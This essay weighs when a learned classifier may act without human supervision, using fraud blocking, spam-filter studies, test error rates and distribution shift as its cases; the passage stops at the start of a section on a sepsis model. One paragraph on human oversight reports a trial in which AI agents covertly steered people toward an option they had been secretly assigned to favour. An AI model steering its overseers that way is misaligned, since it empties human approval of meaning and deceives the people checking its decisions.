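# When a learned classifier may act without human supervision

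## Classifier errors and the three criteria for tolerating them

A classifier is a program that assigns each case it receives to a category. Email services use classifiers to detect spam, and banks use them to detect card payments that look like fraud. In a learned classifier, developers choose the categories and the properties that describe each case, and a learning algorithm works out the sorting rule from many past examples. Often the output takes effect immediately, so a message disappears from the inbox or a payment fails without anyone having reviewed the decision. Every classifier gets some cases wrong. Whether it should run without human supervision depends on what those mistakes do, whom they affect, and what would happen otherwise.

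"Unsupervised learning" is a way of training and is unrelated to whether a classifier acts without human supervision. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research explains in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018) that supervised learning uses labelled examples, such as millions of pictures marked "cat" or "bus", while unsupervised learning looks for patterns in data without labels. A bank can train a fraud classifier by supervised learning and then let it block cards without human supervision.

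### From score to decision

Many classifiers with two categories work in two steps, as Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini explain in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018). The program first computes a score, which one can loosely read as the probability that the case belongs to the category sought. It then compares the score with a threshold. If a bank sets its threshold at 0.8, it blocks a payment that scores 0.85 and lets through one that scores 0.75.

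A false positive is a case the classifier wrongly puts in the category the system acts on, here a legitimate payment that the bank blocks. A false negative is a case that belongs in that category but that the classifier leaves out. The two errors are seldom equally harmful. Scantamburlo and colleagues point out that deleting a valid email may do more damage than keeping an unwanted one, and that which error is worse in a home pregnancy test depends on the situation.

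No threshold eliminates both missed thefts and blocked honest payments. A customer who buys a laptop abroad at three in the morning may leave the same data as a thief, and so receive the same score. Any threshold within the range where the scores of honest payments and thefts overlap will block some honest payments and let some thefts through. Raising the threshold blocks fewer honest payments but misses more thefts. Engineers often plot this trade-off as a curve, with the share of frauds caught against the share of honest payments blocked at every possible threshold. Moving the threshold selects a different point on the curve, while a better classifier catches more fraud for the same share of honest payments blocked. The best threshold depends on how harmful a missed theft is compared with a blocked honest payment.

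The number of false alarms also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that belong to the category sought. Suppose a bank handles a million payments and 1,000 of them are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.1%. Its classifier catches 95% of the frauds and wrongly blocks 1% of the honest payments. It then stops 950 frauds and 9,990 honest payments, so more than nine in ten of the blocked payments are honest. If 10% of payments were fraudulent, the same classifier would stop 95,000 frauds and only 9,000 honest payments. When the thing sought is rarer than the test's false alarms, most alarms are false even if the test is extremely accurate. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) mention this effect, usually called the "false positive paradox", in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*.

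Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a program sorts correctly, does not show this. The bank's classifier is right about 99.0% of the time, but a program that never blocked anything would be right 99.9% of the time and would stop no fraud. All these rates come from tests, so they hold in actual use only as long as the payments resemble those in the test.

### Degrees of human supervision

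With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the output takes effect and people learn of it afterwards, if at all. At the bank, a clerk might confirm every block, watch the blocks appear and lift the doubtful ones, or do neither. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) distinguishes "in" from "on" only by whether the person has to respond actively or can remain passive.

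The phrase "human in the loop" is also used more loosely. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) counts anyone who marks an email as spam as a human in the loop because the mark helps train the filter, even though that person doesn't approve any of the filter's later decisions.

To be of any use, a person on the loop needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to step in, and a working means of doing so, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). Attention decays even when these conditions are met. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which Zerilli and colleagues cite, reports from studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A good machine makes this worse because its operators start to assume that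 it never fails. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, seems to affect experts as much as novices, and training does little to reduce it.

Requiring a clerk to approve a block beforehand does not guarantee that the clerk makes the decision, either. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports a trial in which people who worked with AI agents chose, 86% of the time, the option the agent had been secretly assigned to favour. That figure does not transfer directly to classifiers, because an agent that can argue for an option probably sways people more than a bare fraud flag does.

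### Reversibility, relative utility and control measures

Reversibility is how fully and quickly someone can undo the harm of a wrong decision, and who bears the burden of doing so. A user can fix a photo filed under the wrong cousin's name with a few taps, but an app that deletes photos it has classified as duplicates may destroy the only copy. Residual harm is what remains after someone has noticed an error and corrected it as far as possible. Some harm often does remain. For example, a traveller whose card is wrongly blocked may miss a train even if the bank unblocks it within the hour. An error that nobody notices stays in force, however easy it would be to correct.

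Rules for automated decisions rely heavily on this criterion. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* grades government decisions partly by how reversible their effects are. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes that banks let software carry out reversible, low-stakes acts alone, have staff review intermediate cases afterwards and approve larger ones beforehand, and keep some acts out of automation altogether. It leaves the hardest part, setting the thresholds, to future work.

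Relative utility is the net benefit of the classifier acting alone, compared with that of a person, a person using the classifier, or no action. A machine that reads handwritten addresses sends some letters to the wrong town, but so do postal clerks, who read more slowly. Requiring zero errors would rule out the clerks too. Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on studies comparing formulas with clinicians. In the median study, the formulas were right 73% of the time and the clinicians 68%. That modest lead is only in accuracy, and the formulas could still make more of the harmful errors.

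A person using a classifier may not do better than either alone. In an experiment by Chugunova and Sele, adding a human to an automated system made people more willing to use it but made the decisions less accurate, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024). *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) calls policymakers' habit of adding a person to fix an algorithm's faults the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

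Zerilli and colleagues argue that, outside special circumstances, nobody should use classifiers for high-stakes decisions unless the classifiers are significantly better than humans. They reason that people who monitor a good but fallible machine become complacent and stop catching its failures. Removing the monitor eliminates this complacency, but it also lets through any failures the monitor would still have caught.

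A control measure is anything other than the classifier's accuracy that limits errors or their harm. One example is the intercom button at a car park where a camera reads number plates and opens the barrier. The camera will misread some muddy plates, and a driver stuck at the barrier can use the intercom to call an attendant. For software agents that act on a user's behalf, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, undo functions where they are technically feasible, and adjustable limits on what the software may do alone. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (2022) stresses the ability to shut a system down before it causes harm. A shutdown switch prevents further errors but, unlike an undo function, does not repair one that has already affected someone.

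### The comparison the criteria imply

Letting a classifier act alone is defensible on grounds of consequences when the expected residual harm of its errors, less the benefits it brings, is lower than the same sum for the best alternative. For each option the sum is:

net harm = (false positives × residual harm of each) + (false negatives × residual harm of each) + running costs − benefits

Invented figures for the bank show how much the residual harm matters. Suppose each fraud that gets through costs £200, a clerk's check of a flagged payment costs £5, and the clerk misjudges one in ten flagged payments, honest and fraudulent alike. If a customer has to wait days for the bank to lift a wrongful block, the block costs £30 in lost time and trouble. If the customer can answer a text message and pay again within a minute, it costs £2.

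| Option | Block takes days to lift | Customer lifts block by text message |
|---|---|---|
| No blocking | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Classifier acts alone | £309,700 | £29,980 |
| Clerk approves each block | £113,670 | £85,698 |

(Each total already includes the fraud that still gets through, so the fraud prevented needs no separate entry.)

The classifier acting alone is the worst option when correction is slow, worse even than leaving fraud unchecked, but it is the best by a wide margin with the text message. The classifier, its threshold and its error rates are the same in both columns. The ranking changes because the text message, a control measure, makes the harm reversible. An error rate alone is therefore not enough to decide whether a classifier may act unsupervised.

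The result depends on values that somebody has to choose. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, which deals with weapons, assigns a very large penalty to classing a civilian as a target. It also notes that such figures can reflect the values of operators, designers or the organisation that deploys the system. A bank that counted only its own losses would value the customer's trouble at close to zero and find blocking without review attractive in either column. Averages can also hide serious harm to a small number of people. An average of £2 per wrongful block might mean a minor nuisance for nearly everyone and a night without money in a foreign city for a few.

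### A related list of five criteria

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) discusses AI models that write, defend and attack software. It bases how much freedom a model may have in each action on five properties of that action, which overlap with these three criteria.

| Ghanem's criterion | Meaning | Nearest counterpart among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Severity of the harm if the action is wrong | None separately; it enters the comparison as the size of the harm |
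| Reversibility | Whether, and how quickly, someone can undo the action | Reversibility |
| Time-criticality | Time available for the decision, relative to the time a competent person needs to review it | Relative utility, since it determines whether human approval is a real alternative |
| Verifiability | Whether a check independent of the acting model exists | Control measures |
| Adversarial exposure | Whether an adversary can shape the inputs, or the action touches the system's own training data, thresholds or checks | None |

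Ghanem ranks reversibility highest, because "reversibility converts an error into a cost". Full autonomy is allowed only if errors can be undone quickly and automatically, their consequences are minor, a strong independent check exists and the system has little exposure to adversaries. Ranking security alerts meets these conditions. When a decision cannot wait for a person, an accountable owner decides in advance which reversible actions the machine may take, and staff can veto those actions and audit a sample later. Ghanem lets a machine cut a live server off from its network under supervision if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it. Otherwise a person must approve each case.

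Adversarial exposure adds something to the bank's comparison. Fraudsters who learn what triggers a block will change their behaviour, and the error rates used in the comparison will be wrong unless someone thinks to revise them.

Ghanem, in turn, has no criterion for whether the machine outperforms the person. Under Ghanem's criteria, a human decides on a severe, irreversible action if there is time for informed review, even when the machine errs less often, whereas the comparison of consequences would leave that decision to the machine. Ghanem's caution is sensible when nobody has a trustworthy measurement of the error rate, but when someone does, requiring human approval leads to avoidable errors. Ghanem concedes that misplaced oversight has drawbacks, and that approving actions one by one at high volume catches fewer errors than auditing a sample.

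### Decisions held off limits

Ghanem reserves some decisions for people however capable the machine is, including changing what a system is supposed to do, accepting the risk that remains, and disabling a safeguard. Ghanem argues that whoever the system is for is entitled to set its requirements, and that current rules hold a named person accountable for its risks. Ghanem grants that a jurisdiction could arrange accountability differently.

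Lowering the error rate would not by itself answer other objections. The ICRC says autonomous weapons raise "fundamental ethical concerns about human responsibility for life-and-death decisions", in addition to the danger to civilians and the legal questions. Scantamburlo and colleagues, writing mainly about criminal justice, hold that to be trusted, a machine's decisions must respect justice, lawfulness and individual rights as well as be accurate. For instance, a system might have to ignore a job applicant's gender, and on their reasoning, more accurate predictions would not be enough to justify using gender.

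A defender of the comparison can reply that these harms should be counted like any others. But a sufficiently accurate classifier could outweigh any harm that is counted this way, and writers who put a decision off limits deny that accuracy could ever justify automating it. They can still accept the comparison for other decisions, and few of them would object to a machine that sorts mail.

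## Spam filters: the same errors, deleted or recoverable

For more than two decades, spam filters have decided what reaches people's inboxes without anyone approving each decision, and few people object. Having a clerk read everybody's mail first would be slow and expensive and would invade their privacy, so the realistic alternative is for users to delete spam by hand. Early research compared filtering with manual deletion and found that the better option depended on what happens to a message after the filter blocks it.

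### A threshold of 99.9%

*A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) describes one of the first learned spam filters. The filter counted how often each of 500 features had appeared in past junk mail and in past legitimate mail. Most features were single words, but others were phrases such as "FREE!" or clues such as whether the message had arrived at night. The filter combined these frequencies to estimate the probability that a new message was junk.

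This method, naive Bayes, treats each feature as separate evidence. That is naive because words like "free" and "money" often appear together in junk mail, so the program counts much the same evidence twice and becomes too confident.

The filter treated a message as junk only if its estimated probability of being junk was above 99.9%, because losing a legitimate message is far worse than seeing an unwanted one. To test it in realistic conditions, Sahami and colleagues trained it on one user's mail from the previous year, 2,593 messages, and ran it on the 222 that arrived in the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and blocked 3 of the 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was junk mail that someone had forwarded with the words "Check out this spam...", and the other two were news stories about hype in the search engine industry. Sahami and colleagues concluded that the user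 would have lost nothing significant and that such a filter was practical for commercial use.

One user's mail for one week is weak evidence for that. The program also overestimated the probability that the messages it blocked were spam. If its probabilities had been accurate, fewer than one in a thousand of those messages would have been legitimate, but 3 of 39 were. Sahami and colleagues doubted that the probabilities were very accurate but still considered the threshold reasonable.

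### Deriving the threshold from the harm of each error

*An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) based the threshold on the relative harm of the two errors. It treated blocking one legitimate message as being as bad as missing λ (lambda) spam messages.

Suppose a message has probability p of being spam. Letting it through has an expected cost of p, since it does harm only if it is spam. Blocking it has an expected cost of λ × (1 − p), since that does harm only if the message is legitimate. Blocking is the better choice when:

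p > λ × (1 − p), or equivalently p > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is therefore t = λ / (1 + λ). A threshold of 99.9% corresponds to λ = 999, so losing one legitimate message counts as much as letting 999 spam messages into the inbox.

Androutsopoulos and colleagues thought 999 was reasonable if the system deletes whatever it blocks, because most users would find losing a legitimate message unacceptable. A system could instead return the blocked message and ask the sender to resend it to a private, unfiltered address. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) describes a request that would include an apology and a riddle, such as asking the sender to put the capital of France in the subject line. A person can answer that easily, but a spammer does not have time to answer thousands of riddles by hand.

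A wrongly blocked message then makes a little work for the sender, somewhat more than deleting a spam message makes for the recipient. For this case λ is set at 9, which gives a threshold of 0.9. If the recipient does not care about the sender's extra work, λ can be 1 and the threshold 0.5.

### The same two blocked messages at different prices

Androutsopoulos and colleagues mixed 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list with 481 spam messages that one of them had received. They divided the collection into ten parts and tested the filter on each part after training it on the other nine. The table shows the results for the simplest version of the filter, which checked only whether certain words were present. It used 200 words at the two higher values of λ and 50 words at λ = 1.

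| | Blocked mail deleted (λ = 999) | Sender asked to resend (λ = 9) | Resending, sender's work ignored (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Legitimate messages blocked | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Spam messages let through | 126 | 111 | 91 |
| Cost with the filter | 2,124 | 129 | 104 |
| Cost with no filter | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Total cost ratio | 0.23 | 3.73 | 4.63 |

The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages. At λ = 999, for instance, the filter caught 73.82% of the 481 spam messages, which is 355, and missed the other 126. Spam made up 99.43% of the messages it blocked, so it blocked 357 in all, two of them legitimate.

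Those two messages cost 999 × 2 = 1,998, and the missed spam brings the total to 2,124. With no filter, the user would receive all 481 spam messages, at a cost of 481. The total cost ratio is the cost without the filter divided by the cost with it, here 481 / 2,124 = 0.23. A ratio below 1 means the user is better off without the filter. At λ = 9 the filter still blocks two legitimate messages, but the total cost falls to 9 × 2 + 111 = 129, and the ratio rises to 3.73.

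The filter becomes worth having because a blocked message can be sent again. The lower threshold contributes almost nothing to this improvement, since it catches only 15 more spam messages. A system that used the 0.9 threshold but deleted what it blocked would still have a ratio of 0.23 if each lost message were weighted at 999.

The comparison does not need an exact value for λ, which can be criticized as a guess. *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* (Cormack and Lynam, 2006) quotes the researcher José Hidalgo, who pointed out that no evidence shows a blocked legitimate message to be either 9 or 999 times worse than a missed spam message. At the strictest threshold, the filter spared the user 355 spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones, so it was worth having if a blocked legitimate message was less than about 177 times as bad as a missed spam message. Losing a message forever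 could easily be worse than that, but having to send one again could hardly be.

A more elaborate version of the filter did pass the test at λ = 999. It reduced each word to its base form and used exactly 300 words. It blocked no legitimate messages, for a ratio of 2.86. Blocking even one would have carried a weight of 999, more than all the spam together. Androutsopoulos and colleagues doubted that anyone could find the right number of words in advance for a real mailbox. The ratio at λ = 999 also rose above 1 only when they trained the filter on all the available data. They concluded that the filter was not viable where the system deletes blocked mail, but made a stable, positive contribution with "additional safety nets" such as resending.

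The companion paper by Androutsopoulos and colleagues uses the address book as another safeguard. Messages from people the user has already listed skip the filter, so it cannot lose them. The paper also compares the learned filter with the 58 handwritten patterns in Microsoft Outlook 2000. On one author's personal mail, the patterns caught only 53% of the spam, and about one in twenty of the messages they blocked was legitimate. The researchers judged the learned filter far better.

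Asking senders to resend has a drawback not reflected in these figures. Spammers often forge the sender's address, so the request would go to someone who never sent the message. Cormack and Lynam call rejection notices of this kind "backscatter" and count them as spam. The owner of the mailbox they studied received so many in one burst that he skipped many without recording whether they were spam.

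### Spam folders and Cormack's measurements

Most mail services instead put blocked messages in a quarantine or spam folder, where the recipient can still find them. This spares the sender any extra work, but the recipient has to check the folder, and a message there is effectively deleted if they never do. According to Cormack and Lynam, the expected loss from misfiling a message depends on how likely the filter is to misfile it, how likely the recipient is to retrieve it, and how much it is worth.

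Cormack and Lynam also tested 11 variants of six widely used filters on a real mailbox, feeding them 49,086 messages in the order one person had received them between August 2003 and March 2004. Most variants received the correct label after each message, as if the user had reported every error immediately. Cormack and Lynam concluded that filters of this kind could remove 98% of spam while losing 0.1% of legitimate mail. With corrections, the open-source filter SpamAssassin did slightly better, blocking 6 of 9,038 legitimate messages and missing 605 of 40,048 spam messages.

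SpamAssassin would pass even the strictest of the earlier tests, λ = 999. Its weighted error total would be 999 × 6 + 605 = 6,599, compared with 40,048 with no filter, a ratio of about 6. But 82% of this mailbox was spam, compared with 17% of the linguistics collection. If SpamAssassin had the same error rates on the linguistics collection, its ratio there would be only about 0.3, which is worse than using no filter. A filter is more useful when there is more spam to remove, so whether it is safe to delete suspected spam depends partly on how much of the user's mail is spam.

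The total cost ratio also overrates having no filter, because it assumes that people who delete spam by hand never lose a legitimate message. The owner of this mailbox began using a filter in 2002, after overlooking two important messages that arrived among bursts of spam. Cormack and Lynam suggest that filters this accurate may reduce the overall risk of losing important mail, because people have less to sort through.

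### Practice and failures at large mail providers

Large mail services now combine several of these measures. Gmail moves some suspected spam to the spam folder and blocks some outright, according to Google's *Learn how Gmail blocks your messages*. *Gmail Emails Going to Spam or Trash?* (O'Brien, 2026) advises users to look for missing mail by searching for a name with "in:anywhere" in front of it, so that the search includes the spam folder and the bin. The user can then press "Not spam" and add the sender to the contacts. Correcting the error takes a few seconds once the user suspects that something is missing.

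Recent public figures on misfiled legitimate mail are scarce. The best-known ones for Gmail date from 2015, when Google announced that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder and less than 0.1% of the mail in an average inbox was spam (Van Allen, 2015, *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam*). At a rate of 0.05%, someone who receives 20 wanted messages a day would find one in the spam folder about every 100 days.

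The Google researcher Elie Bursztein gives the same two percentages in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (2018). He explains that Google chose to miss more spam so that it would misfile less legitimate mail, because users mind spending a second or two deleting spam much less than missing something important. Bursztein calls the 0.1% a false negative rate, which would be the share of spam that the filter missed, but in the 2015 announcement it was the share of inbox mail that was spam.

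Microsoft (2026) compares how many serious threats its Defender filter and rival products let through, but gives no false positive rate. It does show that providers now keep correcting missed threats after delivery. From February to April 2026, Defender removed about 96% of the malicious messages that were taken out of inboxes after delivery, up from 70.8% in the previous quarter, and add-on products removed the rest. Campus Technology's *Email Security Transparency Dashboard Added to Office 365 Defender* (2025) describes a display that shows each business customer the false positive and false negative rates for its own mail. Virus Bulletin (2026) found no false positives in two add-on filters for Microsoft 365 in a May 2026 test, though this does not measure the errors of Microsoft's own filter.

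A spam filter with a low average error rate can still misfile mail for many people at once after a faulty update. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that in April 2025 a learned model at Microsoft marked genuine messages from the software company Adobe as spam for two days because they resembled spam. The day after that problem ended, another problem with a learned model began to affect mail from Gmail accounts. BornCity's *Exchange Online* reports that Microsoft fixed it about a week later by restoring the earlier version of the model.

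Handwritten rules can fail in the same way. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026), a notice to customers, attributes the quarantining of legitimate mail between 5 and 12 February 2026 to an updated rule about web links. Microsoft could later release the messages because they had been quarantined rather than deleted, though some may have been a week late.

Gmail had the opposite problem on 24 January 2026, when its spam checks failed at a high rate for nearly five hours. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) describes how the service delivered unchecked messages with a warning banner. Automated monitoring alerted engineers within ten minutes, and Google reports that no mail was lost, although some arrived up to ten minutes late. Delivering mail when the classifier is not working makes sense if losing a message is worse than receiving an unwanted one, but users need the banner because they must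 then spot dangerous messages themselves.

### Why errors are easy to notice and harder to count

Spam filtering has an advantage over many other uses of classifiers because the person affected usually knows the right answer. Recipients can tell at a glance whether they wanted a message and can report an error with one click. Their reports show developers what went wrong and provide new training data.

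In Cormack and Lynam's test, SpamAssassin missed 7.5% of spam in its standard setup without user feedback and 1.5% with it. It lost six legitimate messages in both cases. A version that used only fixed rules missed more spam over the months because the spam changed, but the filters that learned from corrections showed no such decline.

Researchers could also test filters on a scale that is rare elsewhere. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) describes three years of public evaluations that tested filters from 35 participants on a total of 721,461 messages. One of the best filters misclassified fewer than 0.5% of the messages in a carefully labelled collection.

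At that level, users make more errors than the filter. Cormack and Kołcz cite studies in which people misclassified 3% to 7% of the messages they were asked to sort. Data from a "report spam" button may be worse, because it counts every unreported message as legitimate, including spam that the user ignored. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% can appear to have a rate between 5.5% and 6.5%. A filter that makes twice as many errors can appear to have a rate between 5% and 7%, so the worse filter may appear to be better.

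Missed spam is also much easier to notice than a blocked legitimate message, because it appears in the inbox, while a misfiled message is found only if someone checks the spam folder or asks about it. If the service deletes the message, the recipient may never know that it existed. If the service instead rejects it with an error notice, the sender at least knows and can try another route. Capstone Technologies Group's *Microsoft Email Security Blocks Legitimate Business Mail Unexpectedly* reports that Outlook and Hotmail have been rejecting some legitimate business mail in this way since 5 November 2026.

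### Job offers, court orders and security warnings

People tolerate spam filters largely because they assume the stakes are low, which is true for most mail. Many misfiled messages are newsletters or advertisements, and unlike a mistaken account closure, a misfiled message leaves the rest of the mailbox working. Personal messages made up 51% of the legitimate mail in Cormack and Lynam's study, and four of the filter setups lost none of them.

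Two kinds of message were especially common among the losses. Automated notices such as receipts, travel itineraries and passwords made up 4% of legitimate mail but three of the six messages that SpamAssassin lost when it received corrections. Messages from strangers made up 1% of legitimate mail but two of the six that it lost in its standard setup. These counts are too small to establish a rate, but losing such messages can matter a great deal. An automated notice may be a security warning, and a message from a stranger may be a job offer from a recruiter.

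Cormack and Lynam are less worried about misfiled mail. They suggest that filters tend to misfile a new sender's messages soon after the user has signed up for something, when the user expects mail and will look for it. That is plausible for a receipt or a new password, but users will not look for a warning they do not expect.

A deadline can also make the harm permanent even when the message is recoverable. Suppose a recruiter offers an interview and asks for a reply by Friday, but the applicant doesn't find the message in the spam folder until Monday. The applicant can move the message back to the inbox but has already lost the interview. A phone call from the recruiter or a daily check of the spam folder would have prevented this.

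A Florida law firm missed the deadline to appeal a court order against its client, probably because its spam filter deleted the email containing the order. The firm had set the filter to delete suspected spam permanently and without telling anyone. In March 2014 a court clerk emailed the order, which required the client to pay the other side's legal fees. The firm's server accepted the message, so the clerk received no error notice. The firm learned of the order only after the deadline had passed.

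In *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017), the appeal court refused to help a law firm that had missed a court order. The firm's computer consultant had warned that its spam filter was unreliable and should not delete mail silently, and later recommended a backup system costing roughly $700 to $1,200 a year, which the firm also turned down. The judges held that a conscious decision to save money was not "excusable neglect". They also noted that the opposing lawyers had a paralegal check the court's website every three weeks, which would have revealed the order in time.

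A spam folder would have kept the order, but someone would still have had to check the folder. The ruling cites earlier cases in which courts also refused to excuse lawyers who missed court notices that their systems had sent to spam. In law, at least, the recipient can be held fully responsible for the filter's mistake.

Letting spam through can be worse than blocking a legitimate message, contrary to the usual assumption. Incogni's *Gmail spam filter* explains that attackers sometimes flood an inbox with hundreds of messages to hide a real alert about a password reset or a purchase. A fraudulent message that tricks someone into giving away a bank password can also do far more harm than a misplaced newsletter, so no single value of λ suits every message.

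Developers can set a different penalty for misclassifying each kind of message, as Aleksander Kołcz and Joshua Alspector did in a 2001 study that Cormack and Lynam describe. A filter could then require more certainty before blocking anything that looked like a security warning. But criminals imitate security warnings because people act on them, so this would let in some of the most dangerous spam. A bank can avoid this problem by also showing the warning in its app, where the customer can see it even if the filter blocks the email.

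## Why a tested error rate may not hold in use

Comparing a classifier with its alternatives requires error rates, which come from tests. Developers run the classifier on labelled cases that they did not use in training and divide the number it gets wrong by the total. If it misclassifies 30 of 10,000 photographs, its test error rate is 0.3%.

That rate is an average and can hide large differences. Suppose 9,800 of the photographs were taken in daylight and 200 at dusk. The classifier could get 10 of the daylight photographs wrong and 20 of the dusk ones, an error rate of about 0.1% in daylight and 10% at dusk. Anyone who used it mainly at dusk would see a much higher error rate than the average measured in the test.

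Developers assume that a classifier's error rate on a test approximates its rate on all future cases. This assumption "underlies essentially all empirical evaluations in machine learning", according to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). It can fail if the test is too small to reveal rare errors, or if the cases in use differ from those in the test.

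### The rule of three

A classifier that makes no errors in a test may still make some later. If its true error rate is p, and the trials are independent and representative of actual use, the chance of getting through n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean test only 5% of the time:

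(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a classifier makes no errors in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that an error rate is below one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error. For one in a million, they need about three million.

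The test gives an upper limit on the error rate, so the true rate may be much lower. A single error in n trials raises that limit to about 4.7/n, and the testers then need 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to establish the same limit. They cannot avoid the extra trials by correcting the error and rerunning the same test, because the correction fits the classifier to that test.

The trials also have to be independent. A thousand frames from a video of one street are much weaker evidence than single photographs of a thousand streets.

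### A separate ceiling for each circumstance

Suppose a camera system makes no errors in 3,000 trials, but only 30 of those trials took place in snow. The ceiling for its error rate in snow is then about 3/30, or 10%. Lowering that ceiling to one in a thousand takes 3,000 error-free trials in snow.

Testing a system in every combination of conditions can take a very large number of trials. Four kinds of weather, three models of sensor and five groups of people make 60 combinations. Testing each to an error rate of one in a thousand takes 180,000 trials in total, and testing each to one in a million takes 180 million. Even this does not give 95% confidence that all 60 ceilings hold at once, because each has its own chance of being wrong. A simple correction raises the requirement for one in a thousand from 3,000 to about 7,100 trials per combination.

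Testers can merge combinations if they have good evidence that a circumstance makes no difference, for example that all three sensors produce equivalent pictures. But they can only list the circumstances they have thought of.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

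This is the best case, since it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' true death rate equals the human one, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate it to within 20%, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Injuries are common enough to make testing practical. The human rate is 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars do no worse. Test drives can therefore establish the rate of less serious harms long before the rate of deaths. Kalra and Paddock note that safer cars are harder to assess, because their failures are rarer.

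If one mile in twenty were snowy, the fleet would need to drive 5.5 billion miles to accumulate 275 million in snow. Developers would also update the software many times during that period, and miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one. Cars already in commercial service can add miles faster than a test fleet, but the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates.

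### ImageNet rebuilt

More trials do not help if they are unrepresentative. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train or test a classifier and the cases it is later used on. Recht and colleagues measured how much a very small shift could raise the error rate.

For the 2019 paper "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?", Benjamin Recht and his colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare image classifiers. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and had online workers check the labels under the original instructions. Then they ran a wide range of existing classifiers on 10,000 of the new pictures.

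Every classifier did worse. The best one's error rate rose from 17% to 28%. When an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the classifier's five best guesses, its error rate rose from 4% to 10%. That loss of accuracy was equal to about five years of progress in the field. On CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures that the researchers rebuilt in the same way, error rates rose by 3 to 15 percentage points.

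Chance cannot explain this, because with 10,000 pictures it should move the result by no more than about one point. Overfitting to the old test does not seem to explain it either. Developers had spent years adjusting their classifiers to score better on those particular pictures, so overfitting should have made the newest classifiers, which had been adjusted the most, lose the most. But the ranking hardly changed, and the better classifiers lost slightly less than the others.

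Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures from their pool of candidates, the classifiers scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. A slight difference in selection, which the researchers had tried hard to avoid, had added more than ten percentage points to the error rate. The old test was still very reliable for telling which classifier was better, but it was a poor guide to how often any of them would be wrong, which someone needs to know before letting one act alone.

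People's lead over the best model also grew on the rebuilt test set. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues had five trained people label the same pictures. On the object categories, the people were 4% more accurate than the best model of 2020 on the original test set and 11% more accurate on the rebuilt one. A classifier can also lose a lead over people when the test changes. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a learned program that beat a champion at drone racing by half a second. After a small change to the course, human champions easily outflew it.

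Distribution shift is still a problem, though those image classifiers are now long out of date. The National Academies write that standard learning methods "break down when the distribution changes, as it inevitably does in real applications". They report that classifiers trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines, and that programs for diagnosing pneumonia do poorly on data from other hospitals.

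### Epic's sepsis alarm

A test can also measure the wrong thing. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use software from Epic, which sells a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Clinicians decide how to respond to an alert, but a classifier that acted alone would have the same measurement problem.

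*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model independently of the company. It used the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them.

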